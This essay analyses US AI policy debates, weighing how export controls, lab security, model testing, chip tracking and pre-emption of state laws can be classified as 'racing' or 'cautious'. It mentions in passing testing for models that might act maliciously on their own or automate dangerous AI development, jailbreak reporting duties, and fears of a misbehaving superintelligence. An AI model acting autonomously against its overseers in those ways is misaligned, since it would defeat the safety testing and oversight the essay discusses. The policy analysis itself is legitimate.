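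A cap on computing power would slow American labs directly, like the shared limit in Gan's model, whereas export controls leave them free to go as fast as their own chips allow. Senators who vote together to keep Blackwell chips out of China would probably split over a cap on how many an American lab may use, unless China accepted a cap too.

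## Five ways to classify an AI policy

A researcher could label an AI policy as racing or cautious by its stated aim, its supporters, its expected effect, the details of its design, or what would have happened without it. These five tests mostly give the same result for two clear cases, faster permits for data centres and a mandatory pause on frontier development, but they often give different results for the four shared measures.

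### The stated aim

A coder finds the stated aim by reading the text of a bill or order and its sponsors' statements. This takes little time, and two people who read the same preamble will usually describe it the same way. But sponsors choose their words for an audience. In May 2026, as Axios reported, Anthropic argued for stricter export controls and better protection against Chinese theft as ways to strengthen American leadership in AI. In September, its chief executive called for all frontier AI development to slow down. A coder who had seen only the May argument would have classified the company as favoring a race.

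*AI Risks* (Schneier, 2023) describes a debate full of coded language, in which some factions want revenue, others care about national security, and most present their own view as the only sensible one. Schneier warns that lawmakers who don't recognize the subtext may also overlook the consequences.

Policy aims also change over time. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy thinking in 2021 and 2022 began with preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general, then turned to slowing China in particular. The broad chip controls of October 2022 came out of that change. Someone classifying the controls would call them cautious based on the earlier documents and racing based on the later ones.

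The worst errors under this test occur when a measure works against its stated aim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that removing safety oversight will make a country secure through AI dominance, and argues that this belief is mistaken. A bill that cut safety rules in the name of security could be classified as cautious.

A coder can also make the opposite error. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes how an administration that had promised deregulation subjected new models to licensing requirements and threats of export controls. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) and the Center for American Progress both call the result a de facto licensing regime for American models. A coder who went by the name alone would file these controls under trade with foreigners.

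### The supporters

To classify a measure by its supporters, a coder collects votes, cosponsors, open letters and lobbying records. The coder can't use a unanimous vote, such as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42–0 vote for the Chip Security Act, to tell one kind of supporter from another.

Racers also oppose each other. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts how Jensen Huang persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on selling certain chips to China, arguing that America gains if China depends on American designs. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term, who also wanted America to stay ahead, called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary.

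Many supporters of AI regulation fit neither label. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an AI-sceptical movement on the American right whose members worry about copyright, children, jobs and theology as well as existential threats. If they backed a pause, a coder would probably classify them as cautious, although some might be content with a fast-moving AI industry that kept away from children.

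*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, offers one explanation for odd alliances. Yandle had expected companies to fight costly regulations but found that some feared losing them. His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they oppose drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts down their legal competitors. The Baptists give politicians a public reason for the law, and regulators like it because it is easy to administer.

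AI companies sometimes have a financial interest in a policy, as the bootleggers did. If the government pays for better security at frontier labs, it protects the labs' own property. Nvidia could sell more chips if location checks made officials more willing to approve exports. But racers and cautious people don't fully match the bootleggers and Baptists, because racers and cautious people both have public reasons for what they want.

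The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes alliances of this kind as incompletely theorised agreements. People agree on an outcome and on a modest reason for it, but leave the deeper question open. For example, they can agree to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

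Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on a general principle, such as liberty, among people who disagree about particular cases. He also describes people who agree on a middle-level principle but disagree about the theory behind it and how it applies. "America should lead in safe AI" is a general principle that nearly every senator could accept. "Dangerous technology should not reach adversaries" is a middle-level principle that Scott and Huang could both accept while disagreeing about which chips are dangerous. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is a particular outcome. Sunstein restates the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) and observes that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. Scott and Warren did this when they talked about chips instead of how fast AI should develop.

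### Who proposed and backed the shared measures

Cautious people proposed versions of the shared measures years before the current bills. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, all of which he thought would lower existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). He wanted the government to track advanced chips, put security features on them, require strict security for frontier models, and have independent auditors test the models. He also suggested limiting access to models over the internet to hinder distillation, which federal agencies now accuse Chinese companies of.

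Racers in Congress have since defended chip tracking and lab security as ways to beat China. They haven't adopted Muehlhauser's proposals to license the development of frontier models, license large clusters of chips, and create ways to shut clusters down quickly. Those proposals would restrict American developers, while chip tracking and lab security mainly restrict thieves and foreign buyers.

*The Elite Eight* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety, lists eight ideas that the centre considered both useful and widely supported. They include national security tests of models, better security at frontier labs, and stronger enforcement of export controls, but not location verification. As evidence of industry support for lab security, the paper quotes TechNet, a technology trade group, which warned that promoting American leadership "will be meaningless if adversaries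 can steal" the industry's secrets. On export controls, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted BIS to have enough resources to fight smuggling.

The list is weaker evidence than a poll. The centre took most of the positions from companies' responses to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and acknowledged that they were only examples. It was also looking only for supporters. Some of them backed less than the centre proposed, which was that independent experts show that powerful models are secure before release. In the statements it quotes, neither Google nor the Frontier Model Forum endorsed a power to stop a release. Google asked for cooperation on standard protocols and safeguards, and the forum asked the government to keep supporting tests.

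Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, anticipated this problem when they applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They wanted to unite people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with people worried about much more powerful future systems. They warned that a badly drafted agreement might state only a principle, such as "responsible AI development", and commit nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named tests would be specific enough. By this standard, racers and cautious people have a real agreement on refusing Blackwell chips to China, but on government testing they agree mostly on the principle.

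Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute seems impossible to settle soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both conditions hold here, since Congress will vote on the defence bill before anyone settles whether superintelligence can be controlled. But Stix and Maas didn't have racers in mind as part of the coalition. They worried that talk of competition and arms races would crowd out the people they wanted to unite.

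### When the coalitions break

Yandle lists several changes that can make a regulation's supporters lose interest in it, including new technology, unexpected costs and new information. For example, AT&T's telephone monopoly lost support after microwave and satellite links created better opportunities outside the regulated business.

A similar change could divide supporters of chip controls. If Huawei's chips became as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, refusing to sell to China would cost American companies money without slowing Chinese labs much. Racers might then stop supporting the controls, while cautious people might still want to keep every additional chip off the market. Lab security could divide the two groups because the highest levels may slow research considerably. Government testing could divide them once testers find that an American model is dangerous.

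Stix and Maas call these agreements brittle because the parties skip the argument that would have shown where they disagree, and they also consider them stopgaps. If racers and cautious people settle quickly on location checks, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer a different policy.

Groups with different priorities can oppose a bill together more easily than they can write one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*). Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the ban threatened the policies each group wanted most, so unions and child-safety campaigners had as much reason to oppose it as people worried about frontier AI. Specific proposals divide these groups, because a union that can get a bill about jobs has little reason to fight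 for a clause about frontier models.

Money can also divide them. Leicht describes a political fund that started with $100 million and was likely to target safety advocates. Such a fund may not be able to defeat a popular bill, but it can get individual clauses removed.

Leicht proposes a deal in which Congress would pass narrow safety rules for frontier models and override some state AI laws. Each side would accept something it dislikes to get something it wants, whereas both sides want a shared measure for its own sake. The votes in Congress could look identical, so the supporters test doesn't distinguish a trade from a shared measure. The difference would matter later, because each side of a trade has a reason to abandon the part it dislikes once the part it wanted is gone.

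Supporters can change position without changing their aims. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by June, after the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, executives who had paid for a campaign against AI rules were asking for formal ones. They may still want to release products without interference and have decided that a predictable rule would interfere less than unpredictable officials.

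### Effect, design and the alternative

Classifying a policy by its expected effect comes closer to what racers and cautious people care about. A coder forecasts whether the policy will lengthen the lead, lower the danger, or both. This requires a theory of how AI development works, and experts disagree about that. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, while the Institute for Progress expected unlimited chip sales to wipe out most of America's advantage in new computing power.

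Both could be right, because Chinese labs could have far fewer chips and still publish strong models a few months late. But a coder who had read only Graylin and Rosenwasser would probably conclude that chip controls do little for either aim, and one who had read only the Institute for Progress would classify them as racing. A forecast of danger is even less certain. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the same increase in the lead can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on how much more hostile the rival becomes.

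To classify a policy by the details of its design, a coder needs the final text and must find out who decides, what triggers the rule, and what happens to a company that fails. This is the best way to tell apart two policies with the same name, such as government tests with and without the power to delay a release. But the details often come too late to classify a bill before the vote. Sunstein observes that legislators can sometimes create an agency only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving the agency to define them. The Chip Security Act similarly leaves Commerce to choose how to check a chip's location. Other details stay secret, such as the benchmark used to decide which models the government previews.

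The last test compares what happens under a policy with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the person classifying the policy has to infer it from similar cases, companies' plans or officials' past decisions. Different assumptions about the alternative can lead to opposite classifications.

Suppose a buyer in a country where smugglers operate wants 100,000 chips. If the sale goes through, 10,000 of them would end up in China without location checks, and 2,000 with them. The checks keep 8,000 chips out of China if BIS would have approved the sale without them, but lead to 2,000 more chips reaching China if BIS would have refused it. Both comparisons are correct, so an advocate for or against the checks can pick whichever one helps.

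The table applies the five tests to all six policies. "Both" means that the evidence supports both labels.

| Policy | Stated aim | Supporters | Expected effect | Details of design | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | Mostly racing | Both | Both, if it prevents thefts | More cautious if labs must stop until they are secure | Both if a theft was likely; otherwise just a slower lab |
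| Government tests | Both | Both | Caution, if somebody acts on a bad result | More cautious if a bad result can delay a release | Caution, if the lab would have missed or ignored the danger |
| Location verification | Mostly racing | Both | Both, if BIS follows up missing chips | Less cautious if checks lead to larger sales | Both if BIS would have sold without checks; more spread if it would have refused |
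| Chip and remote-computing controls | Both | Both, with some racers opposed | Racing; the effect on danger is disputed | Racing now; more cautious if tied to a treaty | Depends on how fast China would have built its own chips |
| Faster data-centre permits | Racing | Mostly racing | Racing | Racing, unless permits require strong security | Racing, if the data centre would have opened later |
| Mandatory pause | Caution | Mostly caution | Caution if rivals pause too; disputed if they don't | Caution, depending on its length and scope | Caution, unless labs would have stopped anyway |

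The supporters column is the least informative for the shared measures, because they all have supporters of both kinds by definition. The design column is more useful to someone writing a law, since most of its conditions correspond to a clause that Congress could add or remove.

Even the clear cases have exceptions. Suppose a company that couldn't get an American permit would have built the same data centre just as quickly in a country with weaker security. Faster permits would then put the chips in America instead, without increasing the total, and a cautious person might welcome that. A pause that bound only American labs would shorten the American lead, which could make the world more dangerous if the rival were reckless.

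### Why two labels code badly

Researchers often check a classification by having two people apply it separately and measuring how far they agree. Some agreement will happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

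Suppose two coders label 20 measures as racing or cautious. Both use each label ten times, and they agree on 12 measures (60%). By chance, both would say "racing" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and "cautious" another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or only 0.2.

These numbers are invented, but they could arise if the coders always agreed about four clear cases and each tossed a coin for the other 16 measures. On average they would agree on 12 of the 20, the four clear ones and half of the rest. Coders could therefore agree 60% of the time even if the labels don't work at all for the measures Congress is arguing about.

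Published writing contains similar disagreements. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* treats export controls on chips and models as part of an American race to superintelligence. Muehlhauser proposed export controls on frontier models to reduce existential risk. The policies differ in scope, since Muehlhauser's would have applied to every foreign buyer, but the main difference is that AI Frontiers considered how the controls would affect rival countries, while Muehlhauser considered how to keep dangerous models from spreading.

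Telling coders which of the five tests to use would reduce the disagreement, but they would still have to decide what counts as racing. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races with China: one to innovate, one to use AI in national security, one to use it in the economy, one to shape the world's AI technology, and a race to the bottom, which no sensible country would want to win. Selling chips widely might help in the race to shape the world's AI technology but also give competitors more power to innovate.

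A third label, "both", would make the coding more reliable but less useful. If both coders gave it to the same 16 measures and agreed on the other four, kappa would be 1, but readers would learn very little from the label on four-fifths of the measures.

### Scoring a measure on four channels

Scoring a policy separately on its effects on the pace of AI development at home, a rival's pace, the spread of AI capabilities and knowledge of the risks preserves more information than a single label. The table shows scores for a rule requiring labs to protect their weights and training methods from routine operations by leading state hackers. The scale runs from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase), compared with leaving security as it is. The scores are illustrative and assume that a serious theft is fairly likely without the rule.

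| Channel | Labs may keep training while they improve security | Labs must stop training until they are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at home | −1 | −2 |
| Rival's pace | −2 | −2 |
| Spread of dangerous models | −2 | −2 |
| Knowledge of the risks | −1 | −1 |

The two versions differ only in the pace at home, so racers and cautious people who disagreed about this rule would know that this was the point in dispute. Both versions reduce knowledge of the risks, because secrecy about training methods makes outside review harder. Labelling the rule "racing" or "cautious" would not show this drawback. Coders could still disagree about whether a score should be −1 or −2, but evidence could help settle that. For example, Anthropic's security work delayed some areas by a few months.

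Adding the scores into a total, such as −6 or −7, would be meaningful only if people agreed how much speed was worth losing for a given reduction in spread, and racers and cautious people don't. Each score also depends on which alternative the policy is compared with, so the coder has to record that alternative.

### Schemes that drop the two labels

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes three goals in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. As an interviewer summarises them in the Council's *The AI Trilemma*, policymakers must encourage the innovation that makes America's economy grow and gives the country an advantage over China, prevent a national security catastrophe, and reassure an anxious public. Mallaby thinks achieving them will take more than the piecemeal measures now on offer.

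This scheme's main strength is that it takes public support into account. Worries about jobs or children have little to do with either racing or caution, but they can decide whether a policy survives an election. Faster permits for data centres might serve innovation but lose public support if electricity bills rise. The scheme's main weakness is that it treats a bigger advantage over China and economic growth as one goal, so it can't show the conflict when a ban on chip sales may increase that advantage but reduce American companies' revenue.

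Winter and Bullock classify policies by whether they keep the government's options open. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will need some government oversight, and that officials will take years to prepare. They would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation but want to avoid slowing innovation.

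Their recommendations include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, more model testing, better hiring, and security standards that labs could adopt voluntarily or as a condition of federal contracts. They estimate that one abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They reject a treaty banning frontier development and a moratorium on data centres because they consider both bad policy and think neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon.

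This scheme explains well why racers and cautious people can support the same preparations. Events since the essay appeared in April 2026 support its warning about unprepared governments. Axios points out that the reporting duty Trump scrapped covered jailbreaks, the kind of weakness that led to the June export order against Anthropic. Officials with regular access to test results might have found a less drastic response.

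The scheme works less well for measures that have drawbacks. Security against the most capable states could slow a lab considerably, so lab security might qualify at a low level but not at a high one. Chip controls aren't among the recommendations, and it is hard to say whether they would qualify. Refusing to sell chips preserves leverage for negotiating a future treaty, but customers who turn to Huawei may never come back. Waiting also closes options. If a pause would work only before AI automates most AI research, a government that spent three years preparing might be ready too late.

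Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They put many AI chief executives in the same corner as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups think AI's capabilities will decide what happens. People who want to protect existing institutions from disruption are in the opposite corner.

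Kapoor and colleagues accept both the power and the bottlenecks. They favour a broad range of defences centred on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and adapt to it. They also want to reform institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask whether drug testing can be made faster and more efficient, which someone deciding between racing and caution might never consider.

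They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so limits on their spread can at best buy time. Under this scheme, the most valuable part of the June 2026 executive order might be the help it gives hospitals and local utilities to find and fix software flaws, because that would still be useful if a dangerous model leaked.

But the chart puts faster data-centre permits and a mandatory pause in the same place when supporters of both believe that capabilities matter most. People who think a misbehaving superintelligence could overwhelm every defence would also object that resilience comes too late. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. The result is a reason to expect more time to adapt, though one round of tests can't establish how much.

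The word "resilience" is also becoming vague. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, use the word in a plan for American infrastructure that increasingly relies on AI. A power company could follow their advice by preparing for its own AI system to fail, or follow Kapoor and colleagues' advice by preparing for an attacker who has an AI system. Coders might therefore disagree about whether a policy promotes resilience as often as they would about whether it is racing or cautious.

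## Whether US policy as a whole can be called racing or cautious

Commentators call whole administrations racing or cautious more often than they apply those labels to single measures. Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's administrations each issued a long statement of AI policy. The two documents have more in common than the usual labels suggest, which are "cautious" for Biden's administration and "racing" for Trump's.

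### Two documents that mix the aims

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in October 2024, instructing defence, intelligence and civilian agencies on how to promote, use and protect AI. Nine months later, the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of recommended actions for agencies. The table sorts both documents' main provisions by aim.

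| Aim | Biden's memorandum | Trump's Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly racing | Faster visas for AI experts; faster permits for data centres and power lines; public investment in AI | Repeal of rules that hinder AI; less money for states with burdensome AI laws; faster permits; support for open-weight models; exports of American AI to allies |
| Both | Protection of AI companies from foreign spies; voluntary tests of models before release | Help with lab security; CAISI's tests; location checks on chips; tighter export controls |
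| Mainly caution | Safety research; bans and safeguards for risky government uses of AI; international norms | Research on understanding and controlling AI; plans for responding to AI failures; compulsory screening of DNA orders |

The Action Plan has 30 sections. By a rough count, 15 mainly serve racing, 12 serve caution at least in part, and three (on free speech, workers and deepfakes) serve neither. The count shows how much of the plan a cautious person could support, but not which aim matters more to the White House, because it gives a short section on biosecurity the same weight as a long one on permits.

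The plan is stricter than the memorandum on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Biden asked agencies to support the development of screening tools. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and would enforce this instead of trusting the institutions' word.

The memorandum called for broader testing than the plan does. It directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The plan keeps the tests for weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't list autonomous malicious acts or the automated development of dangerous models among its national security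 tests of American models.

The stated reasons don't separate the two administrations well either. Biden's memorandum presents testing as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", which is a racing reason for a measure that also serves caution. The Action Plan supports research into how models work partly because the armed forces can't safely rely on systems they can't predict.

The documents differ more clearly on the government's own use of AI. Biden ordered a list of prohibited uses in national security and minimum safeguards for others, though agencies could get waivers. The Action Plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Internationally, Biden counted leadership in setting global norms as part of success, while the plan opposes international codes of conduct that it describes as vague or burdensome.

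Analysts emphasized different parts of each document. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro, 2024) says the National Security Memorandum on AI showed that the Biden administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes the memorandum as a promise to balance security against privacy and human rights. A commentator quoted in ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* called its goals nearly contradictory, because strict safety rules could slow the innovation it was meant to encourage. The memorandum contains support for all three readings, since it spends nearly 40 pages on a wide range of issues, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

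The Action Plan's title and opening encourage readers to see it as a racing policy. The White House's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) accordingly describes a plan for American supremacy over China, and GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race* describes permission for the industry to move as fast as it likes.

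In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised provisions that would increase oversight and reduce risk while keeping America's lead. It considered many of them part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, but expected more division over the limits on funding for states. That was a good guess, since both parties could support the research and testing, while the funding limits required a state to give up something to keep its money.

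### Why shared measures are weak evidence of motive

Shared measures reveal little about a government's motive because either kind of government would probably adopt them. A likelihood ratio shows how little:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the government is racing ÷ probability of the evidence if it is cautious.

An observer updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Suppose a racing government would adopt a particular measure with probability 0.8 and a cautious one with probability 0.7. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the government is racing at only 53%. The table extends the example, and all its numbers are illustrative.

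| Evidence | Probability if racing | Probability if cautious | Ratio | Chance of racing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared measure adopted | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Four independent shared measures adopted | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 63% |
| One shared measure rejected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 40% |
| One measure adopted that racers like far more | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |

An observer would need to see 14 independent shared measures to learn as much as from the single measure in the last row. The observer also learns more when a government rejects a shared measure than when it adopts one, because rejection is rarer for both kinds of government and its probability differs between them by a larger proportion.

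Even 1.7 is probably too high for the four measures in the American debate, because they aren't independent. A government worried about China has the same reason to guard its labs, track its chips and restrict exports. In the extreme case, where a government that adopts one of the four always adopts the others, all four together provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio stays at 1.14.

The version of a measure that a government adopts can reveal much more than the measure's name. Suppose the probability that a government would give its testers the legal power to block a release is 0.2 if it is racing and 0.7 if it is cautious. Adopting tests with that power would then be evidence for caution over racing by 3.5 to 1, whereas adopting tests without it might not be evidence for either.

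The calculation also assumes that a government is either racing or cautious. A president might instead restrict chips to gain leverage in a trade dispute, or hold back a model because of a grudge against the company. Finding that a measure is six times as likely under racing as under caution doesn't rule out such a motive. Choices where racing and caution conflict are better evidence than measures that serve both, but other motives could explain those choices too.

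### Pre-emption of state AI laws

Federal pre-emption would override state laws on AI. Racers support it because a lab can move faster under one set of rules, or none, than under fifty. Many cautious people oppose it because states such as California have passed binding rules for frontier developers while Congress has not.

The Action Plan took a middle position on state AI laws. It asked agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, but accepted the states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. In Congress, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Months later, by November 2025, Republicans were again looking for a way to block enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

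In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

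House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft resembles the trade Leicht had proposed, in which each side accepts something it dislikes. Leicht argued that a federal copy of California's SB 53 wouldn't win over safety advocates, who would need at least light testing before deployment or some regulation of the companies themselves. In return, the override would have to cover more subjects than the new safety rules. The draft's quick rejection suggests that the politics are at least as hard as Leicht feared, since most of the people whose support it needed rejected it even though it included audits.

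The question was still open at the end of November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October, reported that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law and that Colorado's AI law was in court.

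Whether pre-emption of state laws suggests racing or caution depends on what replaces them. A cautious government would be very unlikely to remove the laws without replacing them, so doing so would be strong evidence of racing. But it might willingly exchange a dozen weak state laws for one strong federal law. A vote for the June draft would therefore be hard to interpret unless the voter explained whether the freeze or the audits mattered more.

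### Open-weight models

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export rules can help only at certain chokepoints. The Commerce Department could get Anthropic to switch off two closed models in June 2026, but it couldn't have done the same with models that thousands of people had already downloaded.

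The Action Plan supports open-weight models. It leaves the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer, and argues that open models help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. A racer who wants the world to use American technology would agree, but one who cares mainly about keeping the US lead has a reason to object, because a Chinese lab can download an American open model as easily as anyone else.

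In August 2026 the administration exempted open models, at least those from American companies, from its voluntary review of new models. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities qualify for review, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also report the exemption.

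The exemption for American open models makes a difference only when a model is good enough at hacking to qualify for the review. A cautious person would especially want to test such a model, since its release can't be undone. The exemption is therefore fairly good evidence that the White House cared more about helping American open models than about catching a dangerous one.

That evidence would be weaker if the exemption were temporary, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that open models could face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The review is also voluntary, so the exemption removed an expectation rather than a legal duty. Biden's administration had treated open models leniently too, since its short-lived export control on model weights covered only closed models.

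Later in August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The list included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI, and the White House science office had yet to deliver its plan for AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The omission could mean that officials saw no need to protect open models or no need to promote them, so it is weak evidence of either racing or caution.

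### The power to hold back a release

CAISI can't block a model's release, and the June 2026 executive order gives the government no authority to do so, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms. Still, officials delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month.

In July the Trump administration reportedly went further. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. A White House official denied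 that the administration approved releases.

Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its newest tools while officials finished the framework for reviewing models. Industry executives thought skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern after the release.

These delays are the best evidence that Trump's administration will sometimes hold back American labs to avoid a danger. They are not strong evidence of general caution, because the danger was to the government's own computer systems, which a racing government would also want to protect. Officials may also have wanted influence over companies, which they gain by deciding who gets a powerful model first, whether or not that makes anyone safer.

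A law that barred a dangerous model from the market until its developer had fixed it would be much stronger evidence of caution. The administration has instead kept its influence informal, so officials can stop a model that worries them but can also allow the next one without explaining why.

### The shifts of 2026

Axios described the testing agreements of May 2026 as a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China. The reversal was less complete than that sounds because, according to Axios, CAISI had kept testing models even though people had expected it, at the start of Trump's second term, to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

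Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the executive order of 2 June as a drastic change in the administration's stance, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasised that its scheme was voluntary.

Wang Daning, writing in a Chinese defence newspaper, reported that the White House settled on a 30-day preview as a compromise between the proposed 90 days and the 14 days that some people in the AI industry had wanted (Wang, 2026). Wang also thought the order was meant to calm public opposition to AI and to serve American dominance of the technology. Wang, who had no reason to favour Washington, therefore saw racing, caution and ordinary politics in the same order.

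Trump's own statements were inconsistent in the autumn. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About two weeks later, he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies would in effect police themselves, according to the Associated Press.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent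 are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The group's stated purpose puts leadership first, but the choice of an intelligence chief suggests that security will be a large part of its work. Trump also promised that the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, who are more likely to ask for protection than for speed. The announcement described coordination and consultation but no new powers, so the group's decisions will be better evidence of whether it favours racing or caution than its name or membership.

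According to Reuters, Trump said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Taken literally, the early November remark ranks the lead above safety, since it treats safety measures as acceptable only until they threaten the lead. This is more informative than calling AI's dangers a hoax or promising American leadership, because it describes what should happen when the two aims conflict. But it is only a remark, and a politician can say something different to another audience.

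The turn towards testing doesn't show that the administration's priorities changed, because a change in its beliefs could also explain it. In the spring of 2026, officials learned that new models could find and exploit flaws in the systems that run banks, power grids and government networks. That would have given an administration good reason to start testing those models whether it cared only about beating China or only about safety.

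### The case that conflicts reveal a priority

On one view, US policy as a whole can meaningfully be called racing or cautious, because a government shows its priority when it has to choose between speed and safety. Supporting both lab security and AI leadership doesn't show that priority, since a government can pursue them together. But if an administration repeatedly chooses speed when it can't have both, "racing" is a fair description and a useful one for predicting its next choice.

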